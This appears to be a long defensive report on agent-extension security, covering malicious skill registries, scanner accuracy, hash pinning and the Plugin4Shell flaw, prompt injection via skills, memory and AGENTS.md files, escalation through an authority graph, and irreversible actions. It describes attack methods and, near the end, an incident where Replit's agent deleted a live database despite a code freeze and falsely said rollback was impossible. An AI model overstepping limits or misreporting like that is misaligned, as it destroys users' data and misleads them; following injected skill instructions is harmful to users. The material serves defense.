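AIR calls all 925 "hijacked". Its figures warrant some caution, because AIR sells a vetted marketplace and gains if customers think the open ones are unsafe. But the weakness is real. If a registry identifies a skill by its repository's address, whoever gains control of that address inherits the skill's users, and nothing prompts the registry to check whether the owner has changed.

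Removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove it from users' machines. Vercel and GitHub took down the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Copies may also survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills from elsewhere. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that somebody seemed to be holding for later attacks.

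### Counting malicious skills

The first large campaign, ClawHavoc, hit ClawHub, the community registry for OpenClaw, in early 2026. In *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi reported finding 341 malicious skills when the registry held 2,857. By 16 February it had found 824, among more than 10,700. The campaign had spread to every category on the site, and the new finds included PDF tools and fake security scanners. Antiy, a Chinese security company, reported the largest count, at least 1,184 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub. Bitdefender made an early estimate, cited by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed carried malicious payloads.

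Those rates come from one registry during an attack. For a wider view, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, started with two other registries and narrowed the field in four steps:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com.
2. They searched each SKILL.md and script for 14 suspicious patterns, such as access to stored passwords or hidden instructions, using a language model to help with the prose. This flagged 4,287 skills.
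3. They ran all 4,287 in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
4. Two of the researchers examined the logs and code of all 762 and compared what each skill did with what its documentation described. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is 0.16% of the total, or about one skill in 630. A single actor published 85 of the 157 (54.1%), using a template to imitate well-known brands. Without that actor the rate would drop to about 0.07%, so a registry may gain more from recognising one publisher behind many accounts than from inspecting each skill separately. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

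Other studies find problems in a quarter of skills or more because they count suspicious patterns rather than confirmed malicious skills. A script that reads a key from an environment variable matches such a pattern whether it uses the key to log in, as documented, or sends it to an attacker. The scan that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills counted these patterns without checking intent. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on one sample of 3,984 skills. It found a critical security issue in 13.4% and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about one for every 52 skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed 627 malicious skills in a much larger collection from ClawHub.

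| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan that Li and colleagues cite | 31,132 (of 42,447 collected) | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
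| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (under 7.7%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | Confirmed malicious skills | 627 (0.95%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 157 (0.16%) |

Even the rates of proven malice differ by a factor of more than 70. The registries, dates and standards of proof all vary, so I see no valid way to average the rates.

 

Liu and colleagues' figure is probably too low. They never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, they ran each container for at most 60 seconds, and they would have missed a skill that fetched its instructions from a web page if the page was still harmless in January. The share of malicious skills also differs from the share of malicious installations, because one skill at the top of a trending list can reach more people than a hundred that nobody finds.

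### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Zhuang and colleagues tested scanners on the packages in their AgentTrap benchmark. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious packages. A judge they built from a language model flagged 80 of the 91, and only 2 of the 50 benign packages.

Suppose it does, on a platform with 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious (Liu and colleagues' rate). The judge catches 87.9% of the malicious skills (80/91) and wrongly flags 4% of the benign ones (2/50).

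| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 141 | 19 | 160 |
| Benign | 3,994 | 95,846 | 99,840 |
| Total | 4,135 | 95,865 | 100,000 |

Only 141 of the 4,135 alarms are real, which is 3.4%. The judge is good at telling malicious skills from benign ones, but there are 624 benign skills for every malicious one, so even a small error rate makes most of the alarms false. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding the 141 malicious skills takes about 690 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about one benign skill in 700.

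The 3.4% is a rough figure, for several reasons:

- Fifty benign packages are too few to measure a low error rate. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and the share of real alarms then falls anywhere between 22% and 1%.
- AgentTrap's packages come from a different population. Zhuang and colleagues made 81 of the 91 malicious ones by adding attacks to popular skills, and they chose benign ones that resemble the malicious ones, so the judge might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary skills.
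- The prevalence is probably an undercount. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.95%, about 17% of the alarms would be real.

Most alarms are false in all of these versions, so an alarm should send a skill to closer inspection instead of blocking it. A registry could reasonably follow Liu and colleagues' funnel, which starts with a lightweight scan, then runs the skill in a container, and finally has a person review it. They report that the strongest purely static method they compared, one that reads files without running them, had a precision of at most 1.1%. This means at least 98.9% of its alarms were false, about the rate expected from the arithmetic.

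The sum also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the scanner, but they can. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes bypassing ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, in most cases with less than an hour's work. Some malicious skills instead hide instructions from human reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes this practice, drawing on 35,878 skills.

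### Analysing text and code together

Many scanners struggle to detect harmful skills because a skill can split a harmful act between its prose and its code. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation skill whose instructions required the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a file. The script sent the file to an outside server. Either half could appear in a legitimate skill, since many workflows make backups and many scripts upload files. An analyst can see the theft only by following the user's document from the instructions into the script.

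Their scanner, SCS, follows such chains by tracking how data flows through a skill. It first uses a language model to translate each instruction into simple program statements from a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. It then builds one graph of how data flows between those statements and another for the scripts, and joins the two. SCS labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its origin is, how sensitive it is and what it can be used to do. Fixed rules carry these labels along the graph and raise an alarm if, say, a private document reaches an unknown server. The language model doesn't decide whether the skill is malicious, which makes the decision easier to reproduce.

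Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Averaged over five language models, it caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly a quarter of the benign skills. The 80.2% depends on half the test set being malicious. On ClawHub, where 0.95% of skills are malicious, the same error rates would make only about 4% of alarms correct. To reach their count of 627, Zhao and colleagues also ran candidates and audited them by hand.

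SCS is more useful as an aid to auditors, because it can show the path the data takes. For invoice-reader, a reviewer would see the supplier's PDF go into the script and the list of bills come out, and any other data flow would need an explanation. But SCS examines only the files it has before installation, so it can't analyse changes the publisher later makes to a web page.

### What a pin guarantees

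A pin is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file or folder. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second folder with the same hash. The reviewer computes *H*(*s*) for the folder *s* and records the result as the pin. When the bookkeeper installs the skill, her runtime computes the hash of what it received and continues only if it matches the pin, so she gets the same files the reviewer had.

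However, the skill's behavior depends on the packages *p* that its script downloads and the web content *w* that it fetches while running, as well as *s*. Pinning the folder fixes *s* but not *p* or *w*. AIR's test skill would have passed a perfect hash check every time, because only *w* changed.

| Route | Does review before listing help? | Does a pin on the folder help? | What else the registry needs |
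|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Only if the reviewer checks the publisher, since the files may be honest copies | Against a later switch, yes; against an impostor who is hostile from the start, no | Proof of identity and a block on confusingly similar names |
| Inflated ranking | No | No | Counts of distinct accounts, kept separately for each version |
| Hijacked repository | No, if the review came first | Yes, until the user accepts an update | A new review when the owner changes |
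| Changed dependency | Only for the version the reviewer saw | No | A hash for every package |
| Instructions fetched at run time | Only for the text online that day | No | Instructions inside the package, or a block on the fetch |
| Copy that survives a takedown | No | No; it keeps the hostile version in place | Revocation |

A matching hash also doesn't prove who wrote the files. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited this kind of gap in GitHub Actions, a service that runs developers' automated jobs, to disguise malicious commits (saved versions of a project's code). GitHub's new lockfiles record the exact versions a job uses but don't establish where those versions came from. A platform therefore has to record who published and approved a version as well as its hash.

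### Plugin4Shell

All of this depends on the runtime comparing the hashes. In May 2026 AIR found that four popular coding agents did not compare them: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

Plugin marketplaces for these agents list where to fetch each plugin, often from a repository managed with the version-control program Git. An entry can pin the plugin to a commit by its 40-character hash. The agents requested that commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Because Git can resolve one name to different things, a repository's owner could make a request for the reviewed commit return other code. The agent then reported a clean installation at the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a later step could replace it with different code.

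An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which a dishonest author already has and an outsider can get by stealing the maintainer's account. The attack worked even if the marketplace was honest. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim had to do nothing after installing a reviewed and pinned plugin from a marketplace they trusted. The replacement code then ran with the access of the person using the agent.

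*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line. After fetching the code, the agent checks that the commit on disk matches the pin and stops if it doesn't. The marketplaces could not add this check, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. AIR notes that a marketplace could refuse plugins from hosts that allow the ambiguous names, but this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI.

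AIR told all four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
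| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

No report of a Copilot fix had appeared by early December 2026. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line version describes pinned installations as immune to the branch changes that the flaw exploits, so an administrator who relied on it would have had no reason to look further. Anthropic did not announce its fix, so a company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent could have left Claude Code unpatched for months. As of 18 September the flaw had no CVE identifier, the standard label security tools use to recognise a known vulnerability, so an automated inventory would probably not have flagged the old versions either.

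A team that builds an agent platform can test for this flaw by giving the runtime a package whose contents differ from its pin and checking whether the runtime rejects it. A test that only installs packages that match their pins will pass even if the runtime never checks the pin.

### Requirements for a registry

The bookkeeper's platform can require four things of any registry it uses, or build them into its own registry. All four depend partly on the runtime, because a registry can't enforce a rule on a machine it doesn't control.

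**The runtime checks a hash of the content.** The hash has to cover every file in the package, including reference documents, because the hostile text in the Paperclip copies was in a secondary file. The runtime should compute the hash from the files on disk each time it loads the skill, since another program could edit SKILL.md after installation. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for plugins, whose common package format would make it easier for a registry to hash each plugin as a unit. But the format doesn't make the runtime check the hash, and Plugin4Shell showed that pins can go unchecked even when they are already in the catalogues.

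**Changed content needs fresh approval.** If invoice-reader's publisher releases a new version, users should stay on the old one until someone has reviewed the changes. Reviewers should check changed text as carefully as changed code, since the agent acts on both. The registry should also tie its "reviewed" mark and install count to a specific version, so that a publisher can't build a reputation with harmless files and then use it to distribute hostile ones. On a hosted platform, the platform's own staff should do this review.

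Requiring new approval for each update delays security fixes as well as attacks. A registry can review urgent fixes first, but it should not let publishers skip the queue by calling an update urgent. A short waiting period for other updates also helps if outsiders are watching new releases. Waiting a day would have protected users from both hostile PyPI packages, which defenders caught within two hours, but not from the Paperclip skills, which went unnoticed for three weeks.

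**Dependencies need pinning too.** The package should list every outside library its scripts use, directly or indirectly, with an exact version and a hash. The runtime should refuse any library that isn't on the list. The skill's instructions should be inside the package, where a reviewer can read them. If a skill needs live web content, such as an exchange rate, the platform should treat that content as untrusted data, not as part of the skill.

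**Revocation reaches installed copies.** Pinning makes this more important because it keeps users on a version even after someone discovers that it is hostile. The usual design is a signed list of banned hashes that the runtime checks before it loads a skill. This stops exact copies, but an attacker can change one character and get a new hash. A hosted platform can instead load only skills whose hashes are on an approved list, which also blocks altered copies. Staff then revoke a skill by removing its hash from the list. The platform also needs a rule for when the runtime can't reach the list. For a skill with access to the mailbox, it is safer to wait until the list is available before loading the skill.

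Revocation stops future runs, but it can't undo earlier ones. Zenity advises companies to treat any agent and its machine as compromised if the hostile program ran there, and to replace the credentials it could have read whenever they can't rule that out. The platform can only follow this advice if it knows which customers ran which skills, so the runtime should record the hash of every skill it loads, with the customer and the time. If invoice-reader turns out to be hostile, staff can use that record to find which customers to call and which keys to replace.

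## How does an extension gain more authority than it was granted?

Most extensions start with all of the user's authority, so they don't need to gain more. Snyk points out in *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown* that every skill inherits all the access the agent has, so invoice-reader could make a payment on its first day without exploiting any flaw.

A platform can close this consent gap by giving each skill its own permissions. A skill has a limit to bypass only once those permissions exist, and the ways to bypass it usually run through something else the skill can influence, such as the agent, a saved file, a password or another skill. A team can find these routes by diagramming them.

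### The authority graph

The drawing is a directed graph, in which one-way arrows (edges) join points (nodes) that represent the extensions, the agent, stored files, credentials and services. An arrow from X to Y means X can call Y or write what Y reads. A file has an arrow from everything that can write to it and an arrow to everything that reads it. A credential has an arrow from every program that can read it and an arrow to the service that accepts it.

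The effective authority of an extension *x*, written *R*(*x*), is the set of nodes that can be reached from *x* by following arrows. We compute it by marking every node that *x*'s arrows lead to, then every node that those nodes' arrows lead to, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. Let *D*(*x*) be the set of nodes that the extension's declared scope covers. Any route from *x* to a node outside *D*(*x*) is an escalation path.

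For the invoice example, suppose that a new version of invoice-reader saves its list of bills in a file called bills.csv, and that its description mentions this. The bookkeeper also has a second skill, pay-run, which her own firm wrote. Every Friday it reads bills.csv and pays whatever is due. If the platform sets no limits on either skill, the arrows are:

```
supplier's PDF  ->  invoice-reader
invoice-reader  ->  agent, bills.csv, payments key, memory file, outside servers
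agent           ->  mailbox, other files, payments API, memory file
payments key    ->  payments API
memory file     ->  agent
bills.csv       ->  pay-run
pay-run         ->  agent
```

Starting from invoice-reader, the search reaches nine other nodes, which is everything except the supplier's PDF. The declared scope covers three of them: the agent, the mailbox and bills.csv. The most valuable of the other six is the payments API, and four routes lead there:

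1. invoice-reader → agent → payments API
2. invoice-reader → payments key → payments API
3. invoice-reader → memory file → agent → payments API
4. invoice-reader → bills.csv → pay-run → agent → payments API

Now suppose the platform gives invoice-reader a sensible list of permissions. It may read PDF attachments, run its script in a sandbox with no keys or network access, and write to bills.csv, but it may not make payments or write to memory. These limits remove the arrows to the payments key, the memory file and the outside servers. They also split the agent into two nodes, because what the agent can do now depends on whether it is running invoice-reader or pay-run. Only the pay-run node still has an arrow to the payments API, so routes 1 to 3 are gone.

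Route 4 is still open, and reading the permissions wouldn't reveal it. Invoice-reader has to write to bills.csv, and pay-run has to make payments. But if a hostile version of invoice-reader puts its author's account number next to a real supplier's name, pay-run will send the money there on Friday. A check between bills.csv and pay-run should let pay-run take amounts from the file but make it take account numbers from a supplier list that no skill can edit. A search that starts from the supplier's PDF finds the same route with one more step, so the check is necessary even if invoice-reader isn't hostile.

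Splitting the agent into two nodes is only accurate if the two skills run in separate contexts. If the bookkeeper uses both in one conversation, invoice-reader's instructions are still in the context window when pay-run starts. Li and colleagues point out that SKILL.md has an optional field for requesting a separate context window for a skill, but the specification doesn't require runtimes to provide one, so the platform has to separate the contexts itself.

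The graph shows what could happen, not how likely it is. A model might well refuse to follow some of these routes, but a team should still count them because the platform can't rely on the model to refuse. A missing arrow is a more serious error, because the search then wrongly marks a node as unreachable. The rest of this section covers the arrows that teams have most often missed.

### The confused deputy

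Route 1 is much older than language models. In his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

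The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user can give the compiler write access only to files the user can already write to.

An agent is in the same position. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of attacks by MCP servers, describes it as using its user's authority while acting on data from a less trusted party. Suppose invoice-reader's instructions are to forward each invoice to an "archive" address. The skill has no password for the mailbox, but the agent does, and the mail provider receives an ordinary message from the bookkeeper's account. The runtime is missing a check on whether invoice-reader may send mail. It should allow the request only if both invoice-reader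 and the bookkeeper have that permission.

This is harder to enforce for an agent than for a compiler. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input, so it was clear where the name came from. A model may compose one email from the user's request, a skill's instructions and three invoices, so the runtime needs rules about how data may flow. Those rules belong with the platform's design for permissions.

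### MCP servers and other people's tokens

An MCP server often has to use another service on the user's behalf. It does this with an access token, a string that an authorization server issues after the user agrees and that a service accepts as proof of permission. Each token should have an audience, the one service that may accept it. If the accounting firm's invoice server doesn't check the audience, it will also accept a token stolen from an unrelated service.

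A server can also misuse a valid token by forwarding it to the next service, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* calls token passthrough. The next service may rely on the MCP server to have checked the token, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. A client with a token that works everywhere can also go directly to the service behind the MCP server, so limits the server was supposed to apply, such as a maximum number of requests, may not work.

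Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains MCP, released the current revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. The main rules on tokens are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

- When a client requests a token, it must name the server it wants to use the token with.
- A server must reject every token that the authorization server didn't issue for it.
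- A server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service, and must never pass on the client's.

The revision's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) adds that a client must store its credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials with another. On the graph, these rules leave each token with a single arrow, to the service it is for. They work fully only if the authorization server supports audiences, so a platform should check for that support before it connects a customer's account.

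MCP proxy servers, which connect many clients to one outside service under a single identity, can be exploited even when tokens have the right audience. Once the bookkeeper has approved the proxy, the outside service may record her approval in her browser and stop asking for it. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and trick her into opening a link that starts that client's login. The outside service finds her earlier approval and skips the consent screen, so the attacker's client gets access to her account even though she never approved it. The proxy therefore has to ask her to approve each client by name before contacting the outside service. The July revision also deprecates the automatic client registration that this attack uses, although older systems can keep it for now.

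The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, which created a new data flow. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now issues a handle, an identifier that the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Baig and colleagues' trials with client names showed that text in the context window can influence tool arguments, so a hostile document containing another customer's handle could get the agent to use it. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that they store each handle under the user ID from the verified token and refuse it from anyone else.

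The token rules may not apply to local servers. In the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional and advised local servers that communicate over standard input and output to take their credentials from the environment instead. A server that inherits the whole environment can read every key in it, which reopens route 2. The runtime should start each local server with only the variables it needs.

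### Skills that share a name

An extension can acquire another extension's authority by using its name. When two skills have the same name, the runtime has to choose which to load. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a company-wide skill overrides a personal one, a personal skill overrides one in the project folder, and any of these overrides a skill that comes with the product. Somebody else's project can therefore replace the bundled code-review skill, but not a personal skill with the same name.

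OpenClaw's order of precedence is riskier. Snyk reports that skills in the workspace, the folder the agent is working in, override both managed and bundled skills. OpenClaw also reloads changed skill folders mid-session, so a replacement takes effect immediately.

The user may never have installed the replacement. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes how Claude Code loads skills from a project once the developer trusts the workspace, including skills in nested folders that the developer opens later. Claude Code also loads skills from an extra directory the developer added only to give the agent more files to read. Someone who reviews only the personal skills folder would miss all of these.

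The damage on the bookkeeper's platform would depend on how it records permissions. If it grants payment rights to the name "pay-run", any skill that takes over the name gets those rights too. It should grant them to a particular publisher and content hash instead. Claude Code prevents name collisions for plugins by prefixing each skill's name with the plugin's. A platform can do the same for every source, and refuse any installation that would silently replace an existing skill.

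### Configuration that runs before consent

Some escalations happen because the runtime acts on a settings file before the user has knowingly agreed to its contents. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), working at the security company Check Point, found three such flaws in Claude Code and reported them in *Caught in the Hook*. All three attacks began when a developer opened a project containing a hostile settings file. Claude Code acted on these files, although developers tend to treat them as descriptions of a project.

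| What the project's settings controlled | Missing check | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | After the developer trusted the folder, hook commands ran without the separate approval that other commands needed | A more explicit warning (August 2025) |
| Automatic approval of the project's own MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | The servers' start-up commands ran before the developer had answered the trust dialog | Servers wait for the user's approval, whatever the project's settings contain (September 2025) |
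| The address for requests to Anthropic (CVE-2026-21852) | Claude Code sent requests, including the developer's API key, before the developer had answered the dialog | No requests until the user has confirmed trust (December 2025) |

Donenfeld and Vanunu's account shows that the hooks flaw was separate from CVE-2025-59536, with its own advisory, and that the hooks ran after the developer had clicked to proceed. Li and colleagues mistakenly file it under that CVE and say the hooks ran before the trust dialog. The order affects the fix, because code that runs before the dialog requires the runtime to change the order of events, while code that runs after a dialog that didn't mention it requires the user to know what they are approving.

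MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the official record of the MCP flaw, rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) rates the API-key flaw only 5.3 and lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. The lower score counts no effect on other systems, but Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key gave them full read and write access to files other developers had stored in the same workspace. A graph would have included that route from the settings file to the key and then to the other developers' files, so a team shouldn't rank its fixes by severity scores alone.

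Anthropic fixed the order of events, but trusting a folder still permits a lot. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer trusts the folder. Claude Code's trust dialog used to warn about those servers, but Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1.

OpenAI's Codex is stricter about hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex hashes each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. The hash doesn't cover the script that the hook runs, so an attacker could change the script without changing the reviewed definition. Datadog's researchers also ran code without a hook, through a project's MCP configuration, which started a program once they had trusted the folder. In Claude Code, a project setting changed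 which program ran when the agent called Git. A platform can't solve this by listing dangerous settings, because any program may use a setting in a way the team hasn't anticipated.

A skill can also run code before the model reads it. Claude Code lets a skill include commands that the runtime executes while preparing the skill's text, so that the model receives up-to-date information. In a test by Datadog Security Labs, a modified skill used this feature to send a login token to a server that the researchers controlled. The model then read the skill and responded that it would not run it, but the token had already been sent. The skill also used the allowed-tools field, which can pre-approve shell commands in Claude Code. Administrators can turn off this early execution with a managed setting.

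The bookkeeper doesn't open code repositories, but a plugin she installs may bundle a hook or an MCP server. Her platform should read a new extension's configuration as plain data, without starting anything from it. Once someone has approved a list of everything the extension would run, the platform can record that approval against a hash of all the extension's files, including the scripts its hooks call.

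### Memory and instruction files

Route 3 passes through the agent's memory and may take weeks to complete. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can get text that reads like a rule into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent then retrieves it in later sessions. Invoice-reader might save a note that one supplier's bills "are already approved". The note would have no effect until the bookkeeper asked about that supplier, perhaps long after she had removed the skill. To find such routes, the team should draw the agent in the current session and in a later one, with the memory file between them.

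Attackers already use this route. According to Snyk, the ClawHavoc campaign targeted two of OpenClaw's persistent files, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions into three kinds, and each needs a different fix:

| Kind | Examples in OpenClaw | Suitable fix |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (what the agent can do) | Skill folders, including scripts | Load only approved hashes |
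| Identity (how it behaves) | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md | Make the files read-only, and ask the user before any change |
| Knowledge (what it has learned) | MEMORY.md | Allow writing, but never treat an entry as permission |

Li and colleagues recommend read-only files and checksums, which reveal unauthorised changes. Both work well for identity files, which seldom change, but not for MEMORY.md, because the agent has to write to it in normal use and its checksum may change every day. The platform should keep anything that grants authority out of knowledge files like this one. If the list of approved suppliers is in a database that the agent can't edit, a false note in memory can still mislead the agent, but it can't add a supplier to the list.

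OpenAI had a similar problem in Codex. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers planted persistent instructions in Codex workflows through a writable AGENTS.md file. OpenAI hardened its workflows and now documents the file as untrusted input. The documentation helps developers who read it, but the model will still treat a poisoned AGENTS.md as guidance, so a platform also has to control who can write to the file.

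### Instructions passed between agents

Some platforms divide the work among several agents. The bookkeeper's platform might use one agent to read mail and another to make payments, so that a hostile invoice never reaches the agent with access to money. The separation fails if the payments agent does whatever the mail agent tells it. Li and colleagues describe how an agent controlled by a skill can put instructions in its messages, which other agents follow using their own, possibly greater, authority. The researchers know of no documented case involving skills, and rely on earlier research in which instructions spread from agent to agent.

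One proposed fix is for an agent to give messages from other agents the same authority as a user's request, rather than that of its own configuration. This would stop a message from rewriting the payments agent's rules, but the message could still request a payment, because users are allowed to. A safer design gives each message only the authority of the agent and skill that sent it. The mail agent can't make payments, so it can't order one either. It can submit a bill in a fixed format, and the payments agent checks the supplier and account number against its own records.

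### Skills that are harmful only together

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills which each look harmless can cause harm in combination. A platform therefore has to model combinations of skills as well as individual ones.

The skills' developers may all be honest. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) defines a composite vulnerability as a weakness that arises when two or more skills interact, each benign or low-risk by itself. In its example, a backup skill leaves credentials in a shared cache, and a debugging skill makes that cache public. To expose the credentials, a hostile web page only has to get the agent to use one skill after the other. A list of permissions would show nothing wrong with either skill, as with invoice-reader and pay-run.

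*Runaway Reaction* (2026) uses a short proof to show why reviewing skills separately isn't enough. The proof counts the ordered sequences of capabilities that a skill allows, with no capability repeated. Suppose invoice-reader can read a PDF and write to bills.csv, while pay-run can read bills.csv and make a payment. Each skill allows two sequences of length one and two of length two, so a reviewer who examines the skills separately considers eight sequences. Together the skills have four capabilities, which allow 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences. The other 56 are possible only when the skills are combined, and one of them is the whole of route 4.

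The pair allows every sequence that either skill allows alone, so if the pair is safe, each skill is too. But two safe skills can form an unsafe pair, because one of the 56 new sequences may be unsafe even if the original eight are safe. Most of the 56 are meaningless, such as making a payment before reading any bill. The count doesn't reflect whether the result of one step reaches the next, but the arrows in an authority graph show this.

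*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) offers a quicker test. It describes each skill by eight technical capabilities and lists ten combinations that a set of skills shouldn't have. For example, reading files and sending data over the network together make theft possible. The graph needs this test too, because access to a file and access to an outside server may each be harmless alone. Three of the ten patterns add no coverage, since each contains a shorter pattern from the list. The other seven will probably flag many ordinary installations, because many useful skills read files or use the network. The eight capabilities don't include making a payment, so the test has no pattern for paying the wrong supplier. A platform should add its own most dangerous actions to the list.

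*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes how a skill can also gain authority when an agent treats its findings as authorisation for another skill's action. If a fraud-checking skill reports that an invoice "looks genuine", the agent may take this as approval to pay it. The fix is to make approval a record that only the runtime can create, so that text in the context window never counts as approval.

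Twenty skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to review by hand. The platform needs to search the graph only once from each skill, because a search follows routes of any length. It can repeat the searches whenever a customer installs or updates an extension, and compare the results with the previous ones. When the bookkeeper's firm adds pay-run, the comparison shows a new route from invoice-reader to the payments API, and the platform can hold the installation until someone has added a check to that route.

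## Which actions cannot be undone, and how does a platform find them?

An authority graph shows that invoice-reader can reach the payments API, the mailbox and the memory file, but it doesn't rank them. When a team with limited time is choosing which routes to close first, it helps to ask how hard it would be to undo the damage done through each. A wrong entry in bills.csv takes a few minutes to fix if somebody catches it before Friday, but a payment to a thief may cost the whole amount.

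### Three classes of action

A reversible action is one the platform can undo completely, such as moving an email to another folder. A compensable action can't be fully undone, but a further step can bring things to an acceptable state with known drawbacks. The usual example is a payment that is later refunded, where the customer gets her money back but both transactions stay on her statement. An irreversible action is one the platform can neither fully undo nor adequately compensate for.

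*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that change course mid-task, traces the distinction to the saga pattern, which comes from 1987 database theory. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step, which a program runs if a later step fails.

Few actions are fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

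- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can satisfy the first condition and fail the other two. Waghmare and Sufi also define a class for changes that are hard to recover from because a human or an outside process has to step in. A platform deciding what an agent may do unsupervised should count these changes as irreversible, because it can't guarantee a recovery that depends on somebody else.

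Irreversible actions are common. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, of which 203 change something. They labelled 115 of those 203 irreversible, but they drafted the labels with AI help and still call them drafts, so the share could change a lot.

The class is also a poor guide to how bad an action is, so a team needs to know both for each action. A mistaken payment of $50,000 may be refundable and still leave a small firm unable to pay wages that month. OpenClaw's threat model rates data destruction and financial fraud "High" but doesn't record whether anyone could recover from them.

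### Deleted databases

A deletion is reversible only if a backup exists that the agent can't also delete. Whether an action can be undone therefore has to be judged for each installation, based on its backups and credentials. The best-known accidents with coding agents depended on those details.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which keeps an agent's experiments away from real data. The agent's wrong answer is a reason to test whether an action can be undone instead of asking the model, which may guess.

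In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates or destroys whole server set-ups from a written description. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he wanted a second project to share the first one's infrastructure to save money. According to Fortune (2026), the automation misidentified the live system because of a mistake in setting up a new laptop, and erased it instead of cleaning up duplicates. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots and two and a half years of records were also lost.

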